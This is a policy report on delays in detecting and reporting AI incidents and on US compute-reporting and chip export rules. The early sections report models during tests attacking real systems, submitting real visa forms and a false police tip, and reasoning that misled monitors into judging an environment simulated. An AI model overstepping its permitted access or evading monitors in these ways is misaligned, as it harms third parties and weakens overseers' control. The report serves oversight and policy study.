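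The company also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it had attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator that closed its file after the July report would have had the wrong number of incidents and an incomplete explanation.

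METR has broader access under its agreement with Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. It can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The investigation is set to last eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's later searches found less severe incidents in a different kind of test, which deliberately gave models internet access. Hoefer describes one test in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real visa form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Models filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

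Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday 8 October, according to Aydogan. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* dates the detection to late September, but no exact date is public. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) places the 19 applications in August 2025. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives the year as 2026, which fits the other accounts better.

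At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a police website. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not from submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

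Anthropic discovered Claude's false homicide tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The police therefore already had a record of the tip when Anthropic told them about it, but nothing in that record had led them to suspect an AI model.

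### The delays in days

The table shows separately how long the developer took to detect each incident and how long it then took to tell the victim. Where only the month is public, the table gives a range from the shortest possible delay to the longest.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | At most 54 | At least 29 | 83 |
| Anthropic: earliest incident in the July disclosure | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 |
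| Anthropic: January incident | 182–242 | Not public | Not public |
| Google: three companies | About 50–90 | Not public | Not public |
| Visa application in May | Unclear | Unclear | 130–160 |
| Visa applications in August | Unclear | Unclear | 38–68 |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 72 | 9 | 81 |

The Medicare figures use Australian dates and count to when OpenAI's email arrived, not when someone read it. Anthropic's three-day figure is for its first attempt to contact all three victims, one of which it had still not reached by 30 July.

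In the two cases with exact dates, most of the delay came before detection. At least 29 of the 83 days in the Medicare case came after detection, and only nine of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable", but even if Anthropic had phoned them on the day it discovered the tip, they would have learned of it 72 days late.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

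The false tip would not be reportable in California because it injured nobody. If it were, a notice sent nine days after discovery would meet the state's 15-day deadline, even though the police had been unaware of the tip for 81 days. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, they would have learned of it on 1 October, six days sooner.

A 15-day deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case. Counted from 12 August, it would have required OpenAI to give notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been 69 days after the breach.

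Reporting deadlines start at discovery because nobody can report an event they don't know about. But this means a developer that never checks its logs may never have to report anything, while one that searches thoroughly creates new obligations. Anthropic's July search led to three notifications within days, and no deadline would have started without it.

The date of discovery is also hard for an authority to check. SB 53 does not require a report to state it, and the evidence for it is in the developer's own alerts, messages and case files. A developer might argue that it only suspected an incident until it finished investigating. OpenAI's "validating and investigating the facts" took at least 29 days, so it would matter a great deal whether the law counted from the first suspicion or the final conclusion.

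Lawmakers could start the reporting period when a developer should reasonably have discovered the incident. This would stop companies from benefiting from ignoring obvious warnings, but it would lead to disputes about what reasonable monitoring involves. More modestly, they could require every report to give the dates of the event, the first alert, the first human review and the notice to the victim. The authority could then see which delays came from poor detection and which from slow decisions.

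### Monitoring tests and searching old ones

Monitoring can shorten the longest part of the delay. Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in unintended ways. The monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The 48-hour figure comes from OpenAI and covers only one case, but it is far shorter than 83 days.

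A monitoring duty would be easiest to define for tests that should have no internet access. In those tests, any connection to an outside address is a sign of failure, whatever the model is trying to do. An alarm on network traffic could have exposed Irregular's misconfiguration before the first break-in. The Philadelphia test was harder to monitor because the model had permission to use live websites, so an alarm would have needed to distinguish a harmless form submission from a false police tip.

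Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its past incidents, they missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably caught this behaviour. Either type would satisfy a legal duty that simply required "monitoring". After the visa and Philadelphia incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

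Searching old logs can find what monitors missed, and uncovered most of the incidents described here. Its main weakness is that the developer decides where to look. Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests that should have been offline and looked for severe incidents first, according to the passage from its October report that PJ Media quotes. That order was sensible, but the 19 visa applications date from August, after the review had begun. Searching past cybersecurity tests could not prevent new incidents in a different kind of test.

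The other objection is cost. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. That is at least $15 million a month, as much as CAISSI's annual budget. A law could reduce the cost by requiring a search only after a serious incident at the developer or at another company that uses the same evaluator or test design.

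The developer should have to state what the search covered, whatever triggered it. Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of test its 141,006 runs represented. Without that information, an authority cannot tell whether "three incidents" is the total or only the number in the records the developer chose to search.

### Telling the victim directly

Victims need to be notified directly, even if a regulator has been told, so that they can fix their systems. Services Australia could not fix the flaw in its portal until OpenAI emailed it, and anyone else who found the flaw before then could have used it. Early notice also gives victims a chance to save their logs, which may be the only evidence outside the developer's control.

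Early notice is useful even though the developer's first account may be wrong, because a victim can close a vulnerability without knowing why a model attacked. Anthropic's July explanation shows that error is a real risk of early notice, but a developer can correct its account later. Kwon now accepts that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

A notification duty would have to specify who receives the message. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox, where it looked like any other tip-off. A rule could require developers to contact a named security officer and get confirmation, and to contact a national cybersecurity agency if nobody answers. That would also have helped with the organisation that Anthropic could not reach in July.

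Notifying only the victim would not be enough, since victims have their own reasons to keep quiet. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement, and Google's victims have never been publicly named. If OpenAI had written to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, when it wrote to Services Australia, the directorate would have known of the breach on 10 September instead of 15 September.

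## The US plan to have cloud companies report training runs, 2023 to 2025

No authority in the EU, California or New York can demand usage records from a company just because it rents out chips. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US government planned to have the Commerce Department collect compute data from both developers and chip owners. This is the clearest attempt so far to gather data from both groups. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the plan before either of the two rules proposed under it took effect.

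### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its rules on developers and owners of large computing clusters. That act lets the president collect information from industry to support national defence. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for its rules on cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity over the internet. IEEPA applies to foreign threats during a declared emergency. The emergency here concerned cyberattacks from abroad, so the cloud companies' duties covered only foreign customers.

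Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order set the model threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Commerce Department chose its own. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

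The two main thresholds correspond to about a month of work. At 40% utilisation:

**10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.40) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

A cluster of that size needs about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit, and the order did not specify a precision. Calder's 40,000 chips would fall short either way, even though they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

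The interim threshold for cloud reports required both a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP and a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so a developer could stay under it by using fewer chips for longer. If a foreign developer had copied Calder's run on an American cloud, the provider would not have had to report it.

### Two proposed rules

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, drafted a rule for each side:

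| | Executive Order 14110 | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act and IEEPA | IEEPA, through this order and one from 2021 | Defense Production Act, section 705 |
| Who reports | Developers, cluster owners and US cloud companies | US cloud companies, which also pass on their foreign resellers' reports | US developers and cluster owners |
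| Threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP for a model, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster, both for a cloud report | Left to later rules | More than 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | BIS |
| Timing | Commerce had 90 days to impose the developer and cluster duties and to propose the cloud rules | 15 days, or 30 when a report comes through a foreign reseller | Every quarter, covering plans for the next six months |

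One of the January proposal's two parts would have required cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks on foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the companies would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. They would keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

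The other part of the plan would have required cloud companies to report any transaction with a foreign person that "could result in" training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Signing a contract for such a run would have been enough to require a report, so the report could have reached the Commerce Department before training began.

The duty depended on "knowledge", which BIS defined broadly. A company had knowledge if it was aware of a high probability that such training would happen, and an authority could infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore could not escape the duty by choosing not to ask why a customer wanted, for example, 50,000 chips.

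AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the contents of a report. Besides the customer's identity, the provider would have given:

- the estimated number of operations in the run
- its expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- how the model's weights would be stored and protected
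- any security breaches in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code

A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to its US supplier, which would have had to forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller broke these rules and did not correct the problem, the supplier would have had to suspend the reseller's service. Civil penalties per violation could have reached the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations could have been punished by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

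The data-centre operator did not have to report. In one of the rule's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on equipment housed in another firm's building, and only the American company has to report.

The September proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required any US developer or cluster owner above the thresholds to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to declare would still have to confirm this for seven quarters.

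BIS also revised the definition of a cluster, raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It excluded speed gains from "sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations and lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which would have removed one cause of disagreement between estimates. The proposal had no equivalent of the EU's detailed list of what to include in a training run.

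BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time. The January proposal would have affected at least 25 providers, and as many as 1,837 if every US telecommunications reseller sold cloud services.

### Would BIS have received both sides of the same run?

A developer and its cloud company would usually not both have reported the same training run, because the two proposals divided developers by nationality. A US developer would have reported its own run, but its cloud company would not have, because the customer was not foreign. For a foreign developer, the cloud company would have reported the run, and the developer would normally have had no duty to report under the September proposal.

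Calder would have had to notify BIS because it is a US company and its run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. BIS would have received nothing from the chip owner, which is Malaysian and whose cluster was too small to require a report. If the French logistics company had trained a model of that size on an American cloud, BIS could have received the provider's estimate but would have had nothing from the French company to compare it with.

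There would have been some exceptions. A US developer training a model for its foreign parent company might have reported under the September proposal while its cloud company reported under the January one. A US company that used its own cluster to train a model for a foreign customer might have reported under both, but both figures would then have come from the same company.

For other large US runs, the cluster reports would have given BIS a rough check. A cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation can perform about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, enough for six runs at the threshold. If developers had declared ten such runs on that cluster in that time, at least one reported figure would have been wrong. But the proposal did not specifically require the owner to say who had used the cluster or for how long, so BIS could not have used the owner's report to check an individual run.

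Other authorities, such as California or the European Commission, would have had difficulty using even this rough check because they could not have counted on seeing the reports. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act prohibits BIS from disclosing confidential business information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to Counsel Stack. This ended the order's instructions to the Commerce Department to require reports from developers and cluster owners, along with the interim thresholds. It also removed the presidential authority for the training reports in the January proposal.

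BIS had already collected some data through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning large models. Their answers were meant to be the starting point for the quarterly reports.

Some of the powers behind the plan survived the revocation. The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, still requires the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The Defense Production Act still allows surveys of industry, and an older order gave BIS the authority to conduct them. A future administration could therefore probably revive the identity checks or the survey more easily than the cloud companies' training reports, which would need a new presidential order.

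Neither proposal appears to have become a binding rule by the end of 2026. AGORA still described the January proposal as proposed and not finalised in a copy from March 2025, two months after the revocation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* gives the September proposal the same status, but in a copy from November 2024, before the revocation. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew either one, but a proposed rule does not oblige anyone to report.

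Federal policy has since changed direction. Executive Order 14409, from 2026, includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary, with no licensing or approval before release. In November 2026, BIS again addressed foreign customers' use of chips, this time through export controls.

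### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

The idea of using cloud companies as a source of information also appears in research from the same period. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt the checks that banks carry out on their clients. They recommend four steps:

1. set a threshold in total operations, and revise it as training becomes more efficient
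2. require providers to verify customers, detect fraud, keep records and report those that match high-risk profiles
3. build the expertise to run the scheme within the Commerce Department
4. persuade other countries to adopt similar rules

They prefer controls on cloud access to a complete ban because a provider can cut off a remote customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. They also argue that a ban would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers.

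Their threshold uses information that providers need for billing. Calder's reseller would charge it for 86.4 million chip-hours (40,000 chips for 90 days). At an H100's peak 16-bit speed, that is at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the run's actual total. The provider can therefore tell from the bill that the run could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, but it needs utilisation data to know whether it did.

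Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers. The January proposal would have made some of them legal duties:

| Role | What the provider does | Closest duty in the January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and infrastructure from theft and attack | Report on the security of model weights |
| Record keeper | Keeps information that an authority may need | Keep identity records for at least two years |
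| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what type of work it runs and how much compute it uses | Verify foreign customers and estimate the operations in a run |
| Enforcer | Restricts or ends service when a customer breaks the rules | Suspend resellers that do not comply |

A cloud provider's role as verifier depends on how much it can learn without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can tell what type of workload a customer ran and how much compute it used from data they largely already hold. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. When a company serves a finished model, activity tends to rise and fall with user demand. These differences show up in chip use and network traffic.

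A customer could try to disguise these signals, and they do not show what a model can do or whether its training data are dangerous. They also do not separate out the repeated calculations that EU rules exclude.

Identity checks can also miss an AI system that takes over a real customer's computing resources. Egan and Heim want the checks to ensure that whoever rents compute is a real legal entity and not an AI system acquiring resources for itself. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents took over an application that belonged to a Modal customer, so an identity check when that customer opened its account would not have revealed a problem.

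### Privacy and trade secrets

Egan and Heim argue that their scheme need not reduce privacy because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. This is convincing for usage totals, but the January proposal would have required much more. Providers would have had to record the IP address, date and time whenever a foreign customer accessed or administered its account. Some companies that commented on an early version worried that it might conflict with EU and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by exemptions.

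The identity checks also had no compute threshold and applied to a wide range of rented computing services, including free trials, web proxies and networks that speed up websites. A person in Lyon who rented one small server would have faced the same basic checks as a company training a frontier model. That person would fall below Egan and Heim's threshold and avoid the checks, which makes their scheme easier to defend on privacy grounds.

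Commenters also doubted that the checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to avoid them. BIS chose not to require national identification numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome. A provider with an approved programme to prevent abuse could have sought an exemption from the identity checks, but it would still have had to report training runs.

Under the September proposal, a developer would have sent its plans directly to BIS, which had to keep them confidential. The January proposal could have required a foreign developer to tell its cloud company when it planned to train, how it protected its weights and whether anyone had stolen them. Some of the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, also develop AI models, so the developer might have had to reveal its plans to a competitor. Trade secrets would be safer if the cloud company reported the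 developer's identity and usage, and the developer sent the other details directly to the government.

### Constitutional and statutory limits

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the government may require some factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. A count of chip-hours is factual, although a confidential report to an agency is not advertising. A developer's account of how dangerous its model might be involves more judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Those reports were public and concerned contested opinions, so the decision is only partly relevant to confidential technical reports.

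The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, also bears on the plan. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that police could not demand a hotel's guest records without first giving the hotel a chance to seek review. But the Court had upheld reporting duties for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), which is a closer comparison because a cloud company would file routine reports under published rules. The case for the compute reports is therefore fairly strong, provided the rules require only facts the company already has and let it challenge further demands.

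It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act allowed the September proposal. The act authorises studies of industry's ability to support national defence. BIS argued that the armed forces would need reliable AI models and that the government therefore had to know how developers tested and protected them. A critic could reply that regular questions about safety tests amount to supervising an industry rather than studying its capacity. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in June 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. No court decided the question because BIS never finalised the rule.

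Congress could remove much of this doubt by passing a law that expressly required compute reports. The First and Fourth Amendments would still apply.

### Splitting work, moving abroad and owning the chips

The "knowledge" test would do little to catch a run split among several cloud companies, unless a provider had reason to suspect that its share was part of a larger run. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They also call for official guidance on what providers may exchange, because competitors that share customer information may break antitrust law. An authority that received usage records from every provider could avoid the antitrust problem by adding up the parts itself, but it would need to be able to identify the same customer under different account names.

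Moving abroad would have been an easier way to avoid reporting, because the January proposal expressly excluded foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies. If an American company owned the building and chips near Johor Bahru through a Malaysian subsidiary, that subsidiary would have had no direct duty to report, though it might have had indirect duties if it resold its parent's capacity. The September proposal covered foreign branches of US companies but, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* points out, did not mention subsidiaries. A branch is legally part of its parent, while a subsidiary is a separate company, so a change in corporate structure could decide whether BIS received a report.

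Some commenters warned that even the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers based in other countries. Egan and Heim think the dominance of American cloud companies gives the United States considerable influence, but they accept that the scheme needs international support to work in the long term. If a provider with no reporting duties offered similar chips, the customers most anxious to avoid being reported would have the strongest reason to switch to it.

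Know-your-customer checks don't apply when a company trains on its own chips, because there is no customer. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could also monitor and record their internal use, but leave the details to further research. The September proposal would have covered these companies as developers and, if their clusters were large enough, as cluster owners. Google, for example, would have reported both its training runs and its computing capacity. Because both sets of figures would have come from the same company, BIS would have needed an inspection or an outside source, such as an electricity supplier's meter readings, to check them.

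## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses export controls to limit who can rent advanced chips abroad. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies must already comply while BIS collects public comments. Under the 2024 proposals, the US government would have learned which large models foreign customers were training in American clouds, but BIS will learn little about those customers' models from the new rule.

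### Why BIS acted on rented chips

Since 2022, US controls have restricted sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but these companies appeared to be free to rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a rise in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres supplied computing power to customers in China.

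The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that rented chips can be as dangerous as exported ones because companies could use them to train or run models that help develop weapons, support cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

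The new rule is still milder than the one for direct sales. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS will consider licences for remote access case by case, but will by default refuse most direct sales to the same companies.

### How section 744.24 follows a chip

Section 744.24 of the export regulations covers advanced AI chips such as the H100, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), chips stay covered after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own product. The usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

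A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

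Suppose the reseller that serves Calder also rents 1,000 of the Malaysian chip owner's H100s to a software company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The 1,000 chips provide about 15.8 million TPP, so a supplier that knew of the arrangement would need a licence to ship more chips to the site.

A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that these checks seem to extend the idea of an ultimate parent from ownership to control.

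The rule also covers indirect access. A data centre can fall under it if a customer from an unrestricted country trains or helps to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. If Calder began supplying its model to a company in Shanghai, the chip owner might need a licence even though Calder is Californian. Calder's 40,000 H100s have about 633 million TPP, nearly 53 times the threshold, though it is unclear how much of that capacity would count as serving the Shanghai company. The chip owner might not notice the problem, because it has no contract with Calder and no record of Calder's customers.

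BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single pool, even if their only link is digital. Splitting the work between buildings therefore does not necessarily reduce the capacity that BIS counts. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

If a data centre begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold after its chips have been delivered, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)" that requires a licence, even though no chip has moved. The data centre's owner or operator must obtain the licence, even if it took no part in the original export. WilmerHale adds that the rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

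Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. BIS also does not define the "significant" computing power that requires a licence, though it presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

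BIS exempts computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as a tool that ranks products in an online shop. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The exemption is uncertain because, according to a passage Katten found in the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

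An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* implies the same figure by equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold is therefore:

**12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip ≈ 760 H100s**

TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so dividing by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic: 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the time needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is:

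**10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s × 0.40) ≈ 33.3 million seconds, or about 386 days**

With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the same chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 193 days. Their TPP would not change, because the shorter bit length cancels out the higher speed.

WilmerHale considers the BIS threshold notably low. A licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let suppliers send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

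Because the BIS threshold measures capacity and the EU's measures work done, however long it takes, each covers activity that the other misses. The table compares three customers, assuming 40% utilisation for the 700-chip run and 34% for Calder's:

| Customer | Capacity | Training compute | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company that runs a chatbot on 1,000 H100s and trains nothing | 15.8 million TPP | None | BIS only |
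| A Chinese company that trains one model on 700 H100s for two years | 11.1 million TPP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | EU only |
| Calder, which trains a model on 40,000 H100s for 90 days | 633 million TPP | 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Both, but Calder's seat is in California |

BIS is concerned about people running advanced models as well as training them, so it has a reason to cover the chatbot. But an authority that supervises developers would learn nothing about training from that customer's licence.

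Few developers would spend two years training one model on 700 chips. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and use them to generate private training data. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the 7,000 chips would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company used the data to train one model, all of this compute would count toward the EU's threshold, even though no site would provide more than 12 million TPP.

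### The separate licence for five countries

Under section 742.6, suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to companies that are not allowed to have the chips.

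BIS will decide applications case by case. It will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). Holland & Knight describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

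A supplier can ship chips to the five countries without a licence if it reports the shipments and the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. If Google bought chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, its supplier could use this exemption. The owner of the chips Calder uses is Malaysian, so anyone who sold that owner more chips would need a licence. Calder is American, but it would probably not count as the recipient because it only uses the chips remotely.

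### Licences, checks, records and reports

BIS receives the licence applications and two kinds of report, but the customer checks and notices stay with the companies involved:

| Duty | Who must act | What the information covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | The supplier, or the data centre's owner or operator after a change of use | The planned shipment or new use | BIS |
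| Customer checks | The data centre, from which the supplier must obtain the results | Who owns and controls the data centre's customers | The supplier, which must be able to produce the information |
| Notice of the restrictions | A supplier that ships without a licence | The need for a licence if the use changes, and BIS's guidance on customer checks | The recipient; the supplier keeps a record |
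| Recommender report | The supplier that relies on the exemption | The restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks performed | BIS |
| Monthly report on US-based recipients | The exporter, reexporter or transferor | The parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and detailed product information | BIS |

Section 743.10 requires the monthly report only for shipments to the five countries under the exemption for American recipients. The report is due on the first business day of the month after each transaction. The supplier must file it, according to Morrison Foerster and Katten's fuller explanation, although Katten's summary says the recipients must.

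Chip manufacturers already had a separate duty to report on their production under section 743.9 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations in *15 CFR Part 743*. BIS also encourages, but does not require, companies to disclose past violations.

Neither of the new reports would help BIS check a developer's training compute. The recommender report gives capacity but not chip-hours, and covers systems that are unlikely to be general-purpose models. The monthly report would show that a supplier had sent chips to Google's site in Malaysia, but not what Google trained there.

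The customer checks could give chip owners a better record of who is using their chips and why. Katten advises data centres to ask customers whether they plan to train models, and to track how much computing power each group of related customers receives across linked sites. This advice is not itself a legal duty, and the records would stay with the company unless a supplier or BIS asked for them.

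### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in May 2025 it would not enforce. BIS had issued that rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for three groups of countries. It also added the first control on exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models.

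The November rule removes the country groups and their quotas, the control on model weights, and the programme for approved data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Under the Diffusion Rule, chip access for Calder's Malaysian chip owner would have depended partly on a quota for all of Malaysia. It now depends on whether BIS grants the owner's suppliers a licence and on whom the owner serves.

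### Can BIS regulate computing as a service?

Critics of the rule can cite BIS's past positions. The agency had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. It had also campaigned for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the use of chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. Congress has not passed the bill.

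BIS answers that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule requires a licence for exporting or transferring the chip, and the remote customer matters only because they determine how the chip is used. This argument seems fairly strong when a supplier is about to ship new chips. BIS had already attached a similar condition to certain exports to China in January 2026, requiring recipients to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

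BIS's argument is weaker when the chips arrived years ago and the operator has only signed a new customer. Nothing crosses a border, and the operator may never have dealt with an American company. BIS's case then depends on whether giving a new customer remote access counts as a "transfer" of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act could remove much of this doubt, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

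### The claim that some services were already unlawful

BIS also asserts that some remote services broke the law before November 2026. Section 744.23 of the regulations requires a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* dates this requirement to November 2023. BIS now says that "for an entity" has always covered chips that such a company bought, directly or indirectly, and chips in a data centre where it was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power.

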